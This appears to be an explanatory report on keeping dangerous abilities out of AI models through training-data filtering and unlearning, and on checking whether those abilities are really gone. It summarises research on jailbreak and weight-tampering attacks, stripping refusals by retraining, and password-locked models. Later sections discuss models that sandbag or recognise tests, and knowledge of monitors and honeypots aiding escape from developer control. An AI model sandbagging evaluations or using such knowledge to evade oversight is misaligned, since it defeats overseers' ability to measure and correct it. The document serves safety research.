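With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain than before. So it was concerned about what models with strong cyber skills might do on their own, as well as about criminals using them.

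Claude Opus 5.5 would be a useful next case because it could show whether the Opus line was catching up. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares it with newer Mythos and Fable models, but most of the Opus 5.5 scores come from tests with its safeguards switched on. A low cyber score therefore wouldn't show that the model lacked the skill.

Comparisons with other companies' models are harder still. On CyScenarioBench, each company's models are tested on a different set of tasks, so a higher score may only mean that the tasks were easier. Even if the tasks were the same, the models would differ in size, training text and much else, not just in whether they had been trained on hacking tasks.

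## Can an ability be kept out by filtering the training data?

Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's post-training, but the model could still learn about hacking from text in its pretraining data. A stricter developer could remove that text before pretraining. Several research teams have tried this on small models, mostly with biology and medicine, and some of their models did little better than guessing on questions about the removed subject.

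The developer first decides what the model should be bad at, called the forget domain, and what it should stay good at, called the retain domain. In an experiment on dangerous biology, the forget domain might be virology and the retain domain everything else. ("Forget" is a slightly odd word here, since a filtered model never learns the subject in the first place.)

A training collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. So people, or a strong language model, label a sample, and the developer uses it to train a small classifier that takes little compute to run. The classifier scores every document by how likely it is to belong to the forget domain. The developer removes the documents that score above a chosen threshold and trains a model from scratch on the rest. Researchers who want to measure the filter's effect also train an otherwise identical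 model on all the text, then test both models on both domains.

Classifiers make mistakes. Lowering the threshold for removing a document catches more of the documents that should be removed, but it also removes more harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that one classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. At those rates, filtering a million documents that included 10,000 hazardous ones would miss 200 of the hazardous documents and remove about 12,500 harmless ones.

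A capable model may learn a lot from even a few dangerous documents that the filter misses. Removing harmless documents is also a problem, because developers are short of good text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines filters that remove low-quality text, and reports that using no filter can work best when a developer has plenty of computing power but a limited supply of text. If even poor text helps a large model, a safety filter that throws away good text could noticeably hurt its performance.

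### Removing hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models to lack knowledge of biology that might help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

They tested the models on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the set of questions that Ren and colleagues had compared with general ability. Experts wrote the multiple-choice biology questions on subjects such as dangerous viruses, genetic engineering and the history of bioweapons. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge because a model that knows the answers, which are fairly harmless, probably also knows harmful things.

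To build the filter, the researchers had a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 scientific documents that accompany WMDP. They kept every training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of the collection. Their strong filter removed all the others. A weaker version, used only in the last stage of pretraining, ran those others through a classifier and kept about half. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

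Some WMDP questions can be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version that measured how probable the model found each answer without showing it the other choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

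The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them further on the hazardous documents. The models were resistant to this training for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually failed within several hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't teach the models the missing knowledge.

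Still, 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' earlier training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such retraining run would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but argue that the text may be expensive, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its documents and questions. So the protection from filtering depends largely on how hard the missing text is to find.

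Two features of the experiment probably made filtering look better than it would in practice. The researchers took the filter's keywords from documents collected for WMDP, which tailored the filter to the test. They also stopped training the unfiltered model once it got half the standard WMDP biology questions right, only slightly better than it would have done by always choosing the longest answer. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing answers from the biology that the filter left in.

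### Removing words instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards a lot of unrelated text when only a few sentences in each are about the topic being filtered out. It can also miss a lot of text on that topic in the documents that remain. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, but the model picked up some French because a few of the pages quoted it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens from the training data. They wanted models that were bad at medicine but still good at biology, which is harder than separating medicine from an unrelated subject like football. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not animal behaviour or non-medical genetics.

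The researchers labelled the tokens using patterns of activity inside an existing language model. Some patterns appear mainly when the model processes text about drugs or diseases, so a token that strongly triggered at least two of them counted as medical. The researchers extended each label to neighbouring words that triggered one of these patterns, so that a label could cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". They then used the labels to train a classifier small enough to run on all the training text.

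They compared three kinds of filtering:

- In document filtering, they removed every document that a classifier judged to be medical.
- In loss masking, the model could read medical tokens but got no training in predicting them.
- In token removal, they also replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never saw it.

The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents therefore lets a developer keep much more harmless text. For any given loss of medical knowledge, models trained on token-filtered data lost less knowledge of biology than models trained on document-filtered data.

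Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, one filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Token filtering slightly lowered the largest models' biology scores and had no clear effect on other subjects.

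A model that knows nothing about a subject might also fail to recognise requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, and refused hardly any ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Perhaps token removal made medical words so unfamiliar that the model could easily recognise them.

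When the researchers started filtering 40% of the way through training, it was about a tenth as effective as filtering from the start. Developers therefore can't wait until late in training to decide which subjects to filter out.

### How far does filtering set a model back?

Rathi and Radford also expressed the effect of filtering as an amount of computing power. They found how well a filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much training an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

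slowdown = C / C₀

Here C is the computing power used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the smaller amount that would bring an unfiltered model to the same level. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

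If the computing power used to train leading models grows fivefold each year, that growth would cancel the 7,000-fold slowdown in about 5.5 years (5ⁿ = 7,000, so n = log 7,000 / log 5 ≈ 5.5). By this estimate, a leading model trained in late 2026 with token removal would be about as capable in medicine as a leading model from early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Document filtering would set it back by only about two years.

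This is a very loose reading. It treats the slowdown as fixed, but in these experiments the slowdown grew with model size. If that continued, a series of filtered models might take far longer than 5.5 years to catch up. Better training methods could shorten the delay by getting more out of the same computing power.

The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it probably relies on extending the trend below the model sizes that Rathi and Radford tested. Under the training recipe they followed, computing power rises roughly with the square of a model's size, so their largest model took only about 900 times as much as their smallest. An unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's computing power would be smaller than any they compared.

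Predicting medical text is also a different skill from practising medicine. Token filtering directly stops a model from learning to predict medical words, so measuring those predictions may exaggerate how much medical ability the model lost. The exam results suggest that the loss was real, but they don't show whether it was equivalent to a 7,000-fold difference in computing power or a 700-fold one.

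Even if the estimated slowdown is accurate, it applies only to a model that continues to train on filtered text. Someone who had the missing text could train the model on it with far less computing than the original training took.

### When the labels are wrong

Filtering works less well when the labels are poor. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their original labels on 11% of tokens. When they deliberately added more errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, but this made the models worse at everything.

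Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, which lets the model learn the forget domain but tries to confine that knowledge to a small group of weights that the researchers can delete afterwards. The method doesn't need to catch every relevant document. A gradient is the set of changes to the weights that would improve the model's prediction of a piece of text, and masking blocks some of those changes.

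The method treats text in three ways, depending on its label:

| Label | Weights in use while the model reads | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Forget domain | All | Only the reserved group |
| Retain domain | All except the reserved group | All except the reserved group |
| Uncertain | All | All |

The researchers train the model on some of the retain domain with the reserved weights switched off, so it learns to work without them. At the end of training, they set those weights to zero.

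Suppose the classifier fails to recognize an article about viruses and labels it uncertain. Training on the article could change any of the weights. But by then the reserved weights hold most of the model's knowledge of viruses, so the model relies on them to process the article, and they change the most. The new knowledge therefore goes mostly into the reserved weights, which the researchers can delete.

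They tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without its proper label. A normal filter would have let the model learn from all of it. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of that amount. The leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

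In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared masking with a filter that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It needed about 5% more computing power than an unfiltered model to reach the same level of general knowledge.

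Masking did not make the biology knowledge much harder to restore. The masked model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover it, the same as with the strict filter and only 25 more than with the weaker one. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, because the models were too small for meaningful results on tests like WMDP. Masking looks like a good way to cope with documents the filter misses, but nobody knows whether it would work on a model large enough to be dangerous.

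Anthropic faced the labelling problem in experiments on removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The researchers had no labelled documents, so they asked Claude models to write harmful and harmless examples, and tested six kinds of classifier on them.

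Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, was the best classifier but cost too much to run on all the training text. The researchers used a smaller model for the whole collection and tried adding Sonnet as a second check. A model trained on text filtered by both had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. A classifier can therefore do well on its own test and still filter training text poorly, possibly because real web pages are too different from examples written by an AI.

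The smaller classifier worked better alone. It reduced the model's score on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, without a significant loss on harmless tests such as mathematics and code. Since guessing would score 25%, the model's lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. This is a modest effect on a model that knew little about weapons to begin with.

OpenAI applied filtering to a more capable model, gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company reused the weapons filter from an earlier model and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes this filtering as ineffective. It is hard to know why, because developers often don't publish how much text they removed, but the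 remaining biology data may have been enough for the model to learn the subject.

### From viruses to persuasion

The successful experiments all removed a subject with clear boundaries. Virology has its own journals, textbooks and vocabulary, so a document that uses none of its terms probably teaches very little virology. This is why *Deep Ignorance* could use a list of keywords to approve most documents for training without further review.

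Persuasion has no vocabulary of its own. A model can learn about it from a sales email, a lawyer's speech, a novel in which a daughter changes her father's mind, or an online argument about whether to get a dog. Planning likewise appears in military history, detective stories, business case studies and instructions for cooking Christmas dinner. A filter could easily find books on persuasion, but these probably account for only a small part of what a model learns about it.

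A developer could lower the threshold until the filter caught most of the rest, but it would then remove much more of the training data. Rathi and Radford tried filters that removed up to half of all tokens, and those that removed the most also made their models worse at non-medical subjects. A developer who only wants to remove medical knowledge can stop well before that point, but one trying to remove persuasion might have to throw out most conversations, and would probably end up with a model that didn't understand people.

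There is some evidence that filtering works badly when a behaviour doesn't depend on particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering can prevent a model from learning precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not from developing general tendencies such as rudeness.

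Persuasion fits neither description exactly. Unlike rudeness, it is an ability, but it does not require knowing any particular set of facts. If the researchers are right about why filtering fails on toxic text, filtering should also fail on persuasion, but none of these teams tested this.

A narrow target, such as the dangerous part of a useful subject, can also be hard to filter out. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing research that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering gives more lasting protection than filtering out a niche topic within one. This is plausible, since a model that knows the rest of a field already has much of the background needed to learn any one topic in it.

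Most takeover-relevant abilities fall somewhere between virology and persuasion in how easily filtering can keep them out. Knowledge of biological weapons is close to virology, while the ability to run an organisation is closer to persuasion because lessons about it appear in texts as varied as company reports and school stories.

Hacking falls between the abilities that are easy to filter out and those that are hard to. Exploit development has its own manuals, competitions and lists of known flaws, which a classifier could probably recognise. Text about debugging also helps a model find security flaws, but removing all of it would ruin the model for programming. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. A filter might make a model like Opus 5 even weaker at exploiting flaws while leaving it almost as good at finding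 them.

AI research raises a similar problem. A filter could detect papers on training language models, but much of the work is writing and testing code. A model trained without those papers would have less information about the field's latest methods, though it could still run experiments for someone who explained what to do.

Filtering may be more useful for keeping out the facts a takeover would require than for keeping out the skills. Information about how a developer monitors its models and what safety tests look like would help a model escape the developer's control. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how AI systems could deceive or sabotage their developers. Rathi and Radford suggest removing text about monitoring a model's reasoning and about honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that testers set up to see what a model does.

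Neither team tested these ideas. The papers use specialised language, so a classifier should be able to find many of them. But an AI that plans well might guess that its developers were watching it even if it had never read about how they do so. An AI that helped its developers with safety research would also need to know some of what the filter had removed.

### Larger models and longer training

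The models in these experiments were tiny compared with today's best, and filtering might work better or worse on larger ones. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, it became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. But a large enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering first improves with scale and then gets worse.

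Maiwald and colleagues found more evidence for the first idea in models trained on proteins instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. They also report that another team saw filtering become more effective as language models grew, up to 5 billion parameters.

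The filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones, but they kept improving at the subject the researchers had tried to keep out. Preventing takeover depends more on what a model can do than on how far it trails an unfiltered one. A filtered model a hundred times larger might know more about viruses than a small unfiltered model does now, even if the gap has grown.

The effect also varied by virus family. Filtering made the largest models much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. Filtering can therefore look successful on average while leaving a model with one of the abilities its developer wanted to remove. Even where filtering worked, further training on the filtered-out proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, though it made predictions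 for other proteins slightly worse.

No filtered model in these experiments went through the long reinforcement learning that leading models now receive. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to follow instructions, and Rathi and Radford gave theirs only brief training in answering questions and chatting. The tests mostly covered facts and text prediction, so we can't tell from them whether filtering would stop a model from carrying out a long task with tools. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use hazardous information when it was in the prompt.

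Filtering could be least effective for broad skills such as planning, because a model could also learn them through reinforcement learning. A model can't easily discover facts about a virus by practising programming, but it might become a better planner by attempting thousands of long tasks, even if its developer had removed every book on strategy from the training data. A developer who wanted a poor planner would therefore also have to avoid training the model on such tasks.

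## Can an ability be removed after training, and how would anyone know it was gone?

A developer who filters training data must choose what a model should lack before training it, and start again if the choice turns out to be wrong. Removing an ability afterwards would be more convenient, because the developer could train one model on everything and then make different versions of it, such as one without virology for the public and a complete one for vetted researchers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests this arrangement for knowledge that is as useful to defenders as to attackers.

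Unlike Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share their weights, versions made by successful unlearning would differ in the weights themselves.

To make a model unlearn a subject, a developer collects a sample of text about it, called the forget set, and a sample of other text, called the retain set. The simplest method trains the model to get worse at predicting the forget set while training it normally on the retain set. This can badly damage the model's general language ability, so researchers looked for less damaging methods.

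### Scrambling the model's activations

Li and colleagues, who also created the WMDP questions, developed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), one of the best-known methods. A language model processes text in layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce nonsense activations at one fairly early layer when processing hazardous text, and its usual activations when processing any other text. The later layers therefore receive no useful input when the text is hazardous.

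The training minimises this quantity:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain set

Here M(t) is the chosen layer's activations for token t in the model being changed, and M₀(t) is the same layer's activations in an untouched copy. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, and c sets the size of the target vector along it. Each term is a squared distance, so the forget loss pulls activations for hazardous text towards this large random vector, and the retain loss keeps activations for other text close to their original values. The number α sets the balance between the two losses.

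Li and colleagues applied RMU to the model Yi-34B. Its score fell from 75.3% to 30.7% on the biology questions and from 49.7% to 29.0% on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score 25% on either set. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, its score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%.

Some losses were larger than that average. In a smaller model, RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the researchers had wanted to keep. They did not try to remove knowledge of chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would be worth the damage to the model's general abilities.

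The removal looked thorough at first. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the activations of models treated with RMU, and the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers also ran an automated jailbreak search, which got hazardous answers out of the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps. The model treated with an early version of the unlearning method still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

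RMU is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises it for disturbing activations without regard to what they represent, and proposes a more selective version. *K-Bench* (2026) compares thirteen unlearning methods in models that work as agents. Some of these methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the input, activations or output while the model is running. A model treated that way still has the ability, and someone with the weights could leave out the extra step.

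### Hidden or erased?

RMU changes the weights in only three layers, and it succeeds as soon as hazardous text produces the wrong activations. Its loss doesn't require the model to lose any knowledge, so the facts could still be somewhere in the other layers. An online post about the method is titled *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*.

Further training might bring the knowledge back, but a model that answers questions about viruses after training on virology papers may instead have learned the subject again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a way to tell which happened.

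Researchers made a model unlearn a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated 20th-century events. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining didn't reveal the remaining dates, so a model that had truly lost them would have to guess. If it got them right, they must still have been in its weights after the unlearning.

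Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal, which requires that the weights after unlearning contain no information about the erased fact. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the true answer, and I measures how much information U(θ) and Y share. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a method that fully erased the date would have left the model with the same weights, apart from chance differences in training.

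They tested three methods, including RMU, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and measured the result like this:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% when the unlearning did little harm to other subjects. This slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that had lost all of it would still guess some answers correctly. For example, if the original model scored 80% and guessing would score 25%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%, which is 83% of the original's lead over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge had never been removed. Much of it also came back after harsher unlearning that had made the models much worse at everything else.

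Unlearning worked better on facts that the researchers had taught the model after pretraining. They trained the model on invented people with random birth years, then tried to remove those facts. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to what guessing would produce, although RMU's was still high. Perhaps training after pretraining makes shallower changes that are easier to undo. This was only one set of facts, but it suggests that researchers who test unlearning on newly taught facts will overestimate how well it works.

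Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on the biology part of WMDP. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the model's weights or activations. These were the results for the original model and four of the methods:

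| Method | Score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting appeared to work almost perfectly when tested only with prompts, but tampering restored most of the lost knowledge. Only the last method resisted tampering well, and it left a model that could barely hold a conversation.

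Within 16 steps, further training undid every method that kept the model useful. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted for up to 10,000 steps. The two experiments used different models and training, so the comparison is rough, but 16 steps is far too few for the models to have relearned the ability from scratch. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier experiment in which a little training on unrelated examples, which couldn't have taught the model biology, restored most of what RMU had suppressed.

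In the terms used here, most models put through unlearning still have the ability. They resemble models that refuse, except that they give a wrong answer instead of declining.

### Copying the model without the ability

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues found a more promising approach, based on why ordinary unlearning fails. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and an otherwise identical model on the English text alone. The second model shows what perfect removal of Korean would look like.

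The researchers then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. But when they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. It had learned to act like a model that knew no Korean, while keeping something in its weights that made Korean easy to relearn. Unlearning methods that train only for the right outputs can therefore fully achieve those outputs without removing the underlying ability.

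The researchers also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A new model starts with no hidden knowledge of Korean, and it can't learn much Korean from outputs that show none.

In practice, a developer has no perfect model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used an ordinary method to make a model unlearn the subject, then trained a new model on its outputs. The new model resisted relearning the subject far better than the first model did, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

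They also tried removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. This test is especially relevant to takeover because it removes a skill, while most unlearning experiments remove facts. The results depended on the unlearning method used in the first step. The best method left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, so the new model had a worse teacher and relearned multiplication and division more easily.

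Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They set its weights to

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

and then trained it to copy the outputs it had produced before the damage. (This α is separate from the one in RMU.) With α at 0, nothing changes. With α and β both at 1, only noise remains, and the developer is back to training from scratch. The more the researchers damaged the model, the better it resisted relearning and the longer it took to repair.

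At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60 to 80% of the computing power. The developer also needs to label only about 0.01% of the training data. But the saving in computing power is modest. If the original model cost $100 million to train, each version made from it would cost another $60 million to $80 million, which removes much of the reason to train one model and make versions from it. The method makes more sense for a developer that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, because it would only have to add the unlearning step first.

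Results on the WMDP questions were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a light version of the damage to a model with 2 billion parameters. The model became harder to retrain, but its MMLU score fell by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That explanation is reasonable, but nobody has shown that a longer repair would fix the problem in a large model.

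Distillation also can't separate abilities that aren't separate in the teacher model. A new model that learns debugging from its teacher will also learn whatever hacking skills come with debugging.

Work in 2026 has made methods that need less compute somewhat stronger. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) extends RMU and similar methods to target minor components of a model's activations. Models treated this way recovered less biology and cybersecurity knowledge when the researchers retrained them. An older technique for resisting retraining gave inconsistent results.

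*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood retraining. It suggests that developers instead repeat the removal after each new round of training. Its method produces changes to the weights that a developer can save and reapply with little compute. These changes lowered the biology score even in models that had just been trained on the forget set. This would help a company that keeps its weights private and updates its models often, but it would not stop someone who stole the weights from retraining the model, or a system that had escaped the company's control from relearning the subject.

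### What a low score can mean

After a developer tries to remove an ability, the model may score no better than guessing on a test of that ability. The ability may be gone, but weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, could produce the same score.

Prompts alone can't settle which explanation is right. One working prompt shows that a model has an ability, but even after a thousand failures, the next prompt might work. Changing the model is a stricter test. In experiments by Che and colleagues, the better of two kinds of retraining brought back at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack in 64 of 65 models. The AI Security Institute then used attacks it had kept secret from the researchers who made the models, and retraining did at least as well in 60 of the 65. Retraining therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak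 could reveal.

Researchers need a model whose hidden abilities they already know to test how well retraining uncovers them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could measure what the models could do by using the password, and then tried to get the same performance without it.

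Training on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs and solving maths problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, often even when each area had its own password.

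Training the locked model on poor solutions from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model outperformed the weaker one but often stayed well short of its real ability, however many examples it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for weapons and cyber skills using examples written by an earlier Claude. That test could have missed abilities in which the newer model was stronger.

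This limit matters for takeover because nobody can write good examples of hacking or strategy beyond the level of any human expert, as a tester can for school mathematics. The tester could instead use reinforcement learning, which only requires someone to recognise a good answer. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden programming skill, but it did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one.

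Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does some of the time. If a locked model solves one problem in a hundred, 640 attempts will produce about six correct answers to reward. If it solves one in a million, 640 attempts will almost certainly produce none, so there will be nothing to reward.

Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than some real models. The researchers taught them both the hidden skill and the rule for hiding it, and did not try to prevent retraining. In an experiment with tiny models, those that learned to hide a skill from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that learned to hide it later, but retraining eventually unlocked all of them.

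### Training the danger in on purpose

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI took the idea further before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, by trying to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Outsiders can retrain the model, so testing only the released version would have shown little about what criminals could make it do.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. It first used reinforcement learning to train the model to comply with harmful requests, until the model refused almost none of them. It then gave the model a web browser and trained it on biology problems, including laboratory instructions with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking competitions and held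 back the professional-level ones for the final test.

The retrained model improved greatly on several biology tests but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task. Overall, it did worse than o3, another OpenAI model, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. On four outside biology tests, the two models scored about the same.

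This procedure can teach a model new abilities as well as uncover hidden ones, so a higher score doesn't show whether the ability was hidden or absent. A score that stays low is more reassuring than any number of failed prompts, because it is evidence against both hidden ability and ability that an attacker could add with the same budget. An attacker with a larger budget or a better training method might still add the ability. OpenAI also did not try the procedure on AI research, which is one of the abilities most relevant to takeover. That made sense for gpt-oss, which the company considered far from dangerous in that area.

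The test also gave some evidence that OpenAI's cuts to the model's biology data made little difference. The company removed the refusals from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that it had trained without those cuts, and gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini.

Research teams tend to use their own attacks, which makes their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many kinds of tampering in one toolkit, with standard measures of how harmful and capable a model is afterwards.

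### If the model recognises the test

A password is only one possible trigger. Greenblatt and colleagues got similar results when the signal was the format of the question. A system that could tell tests from real work might use that difference as the trigger and do badly whenever a task looked like a test. Testers could not find the right prompt just by asking, because the system would be checking for signs of a test.

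Training on good examples should still work fairly well, since it changes the weights directly and doesn't depend on whether the system tries. But the examples have to come from the kind of task the system is underperforming on. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training locked models on other kinds of task did little to unlock them.

Reinforcement learning is easier to resist, because a system that never produced a good answer during training would give the tester nothing to reward. This happened with the locked models that were too weak at mathematics, which were imitating bad answers. A system that understood how its training worked might withhold good answers deliberately, especially on tasks where no human could supply a correct example.

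How a model was trained therefore matters as well as its test score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test uncovers a hidden ability 90% of the time and finds none in a particular model. If we had thought there was a 50% chance that the model lacked the ability, we should now be about 91% sure. If we had thought the chance was only 10%, as might be sensible for a model treated with RMU, we should be only about 53% sure. The same result should thus reassure us more about a model that never saw the relevant text than about one that saw it and then unlearned it.

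Removal is harder to check for skills than for facts. Deeb and Roger's method works only with facts that can't be inferred from one another, and they acknowledge that it can't test whether a model has lost an ability such as coding. Practising one kind of programming makes a model better at other kinds, so improvement after retraining wouldn't show that the model had kept the skill. The best alternative is to test whether the model relearns the skill any faster than one that never had it. Lee and colleagues could do this because their models were small enough to train twice.

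## Could a capable system regain an ability that was left out?

Even a model that never had a skill may be able to learn it, as a manager who moves to Madrid learns Spanish. Developers want AI systems to learn on the job in the same way, because no training covers every task a customer might bring. If such a system needed to hack to reach some goal, it could start learning how, and leaving cyber tasks out of its training would only have delayed the problem.

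This objection is harder to answer for more general systems. ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs AI tests, defines artificial general intelligence in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that met this definition could not permanently lack any ability that people can learn.

A system could get a missing skill by reading about it, working it out from what it already knows, practising, or using a person or another system that has the skill. Some evidence supports each of these, though much of it comes from tests far easier than taking over the world.

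### Reading about it

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Anything it learns during use exists only in its context, the text available to it at that moment, including its instructions, any documents it has received and what it has written so far.

*UnUnlearning* (2024) points out that if a developer removes knowledge from a model and someone then supplies it in the prompt, the model can act as if it had never lost it. The paper argues that even perfect unlearning would therefore not be enough, and that developers would still have to filter content while the model was in use.

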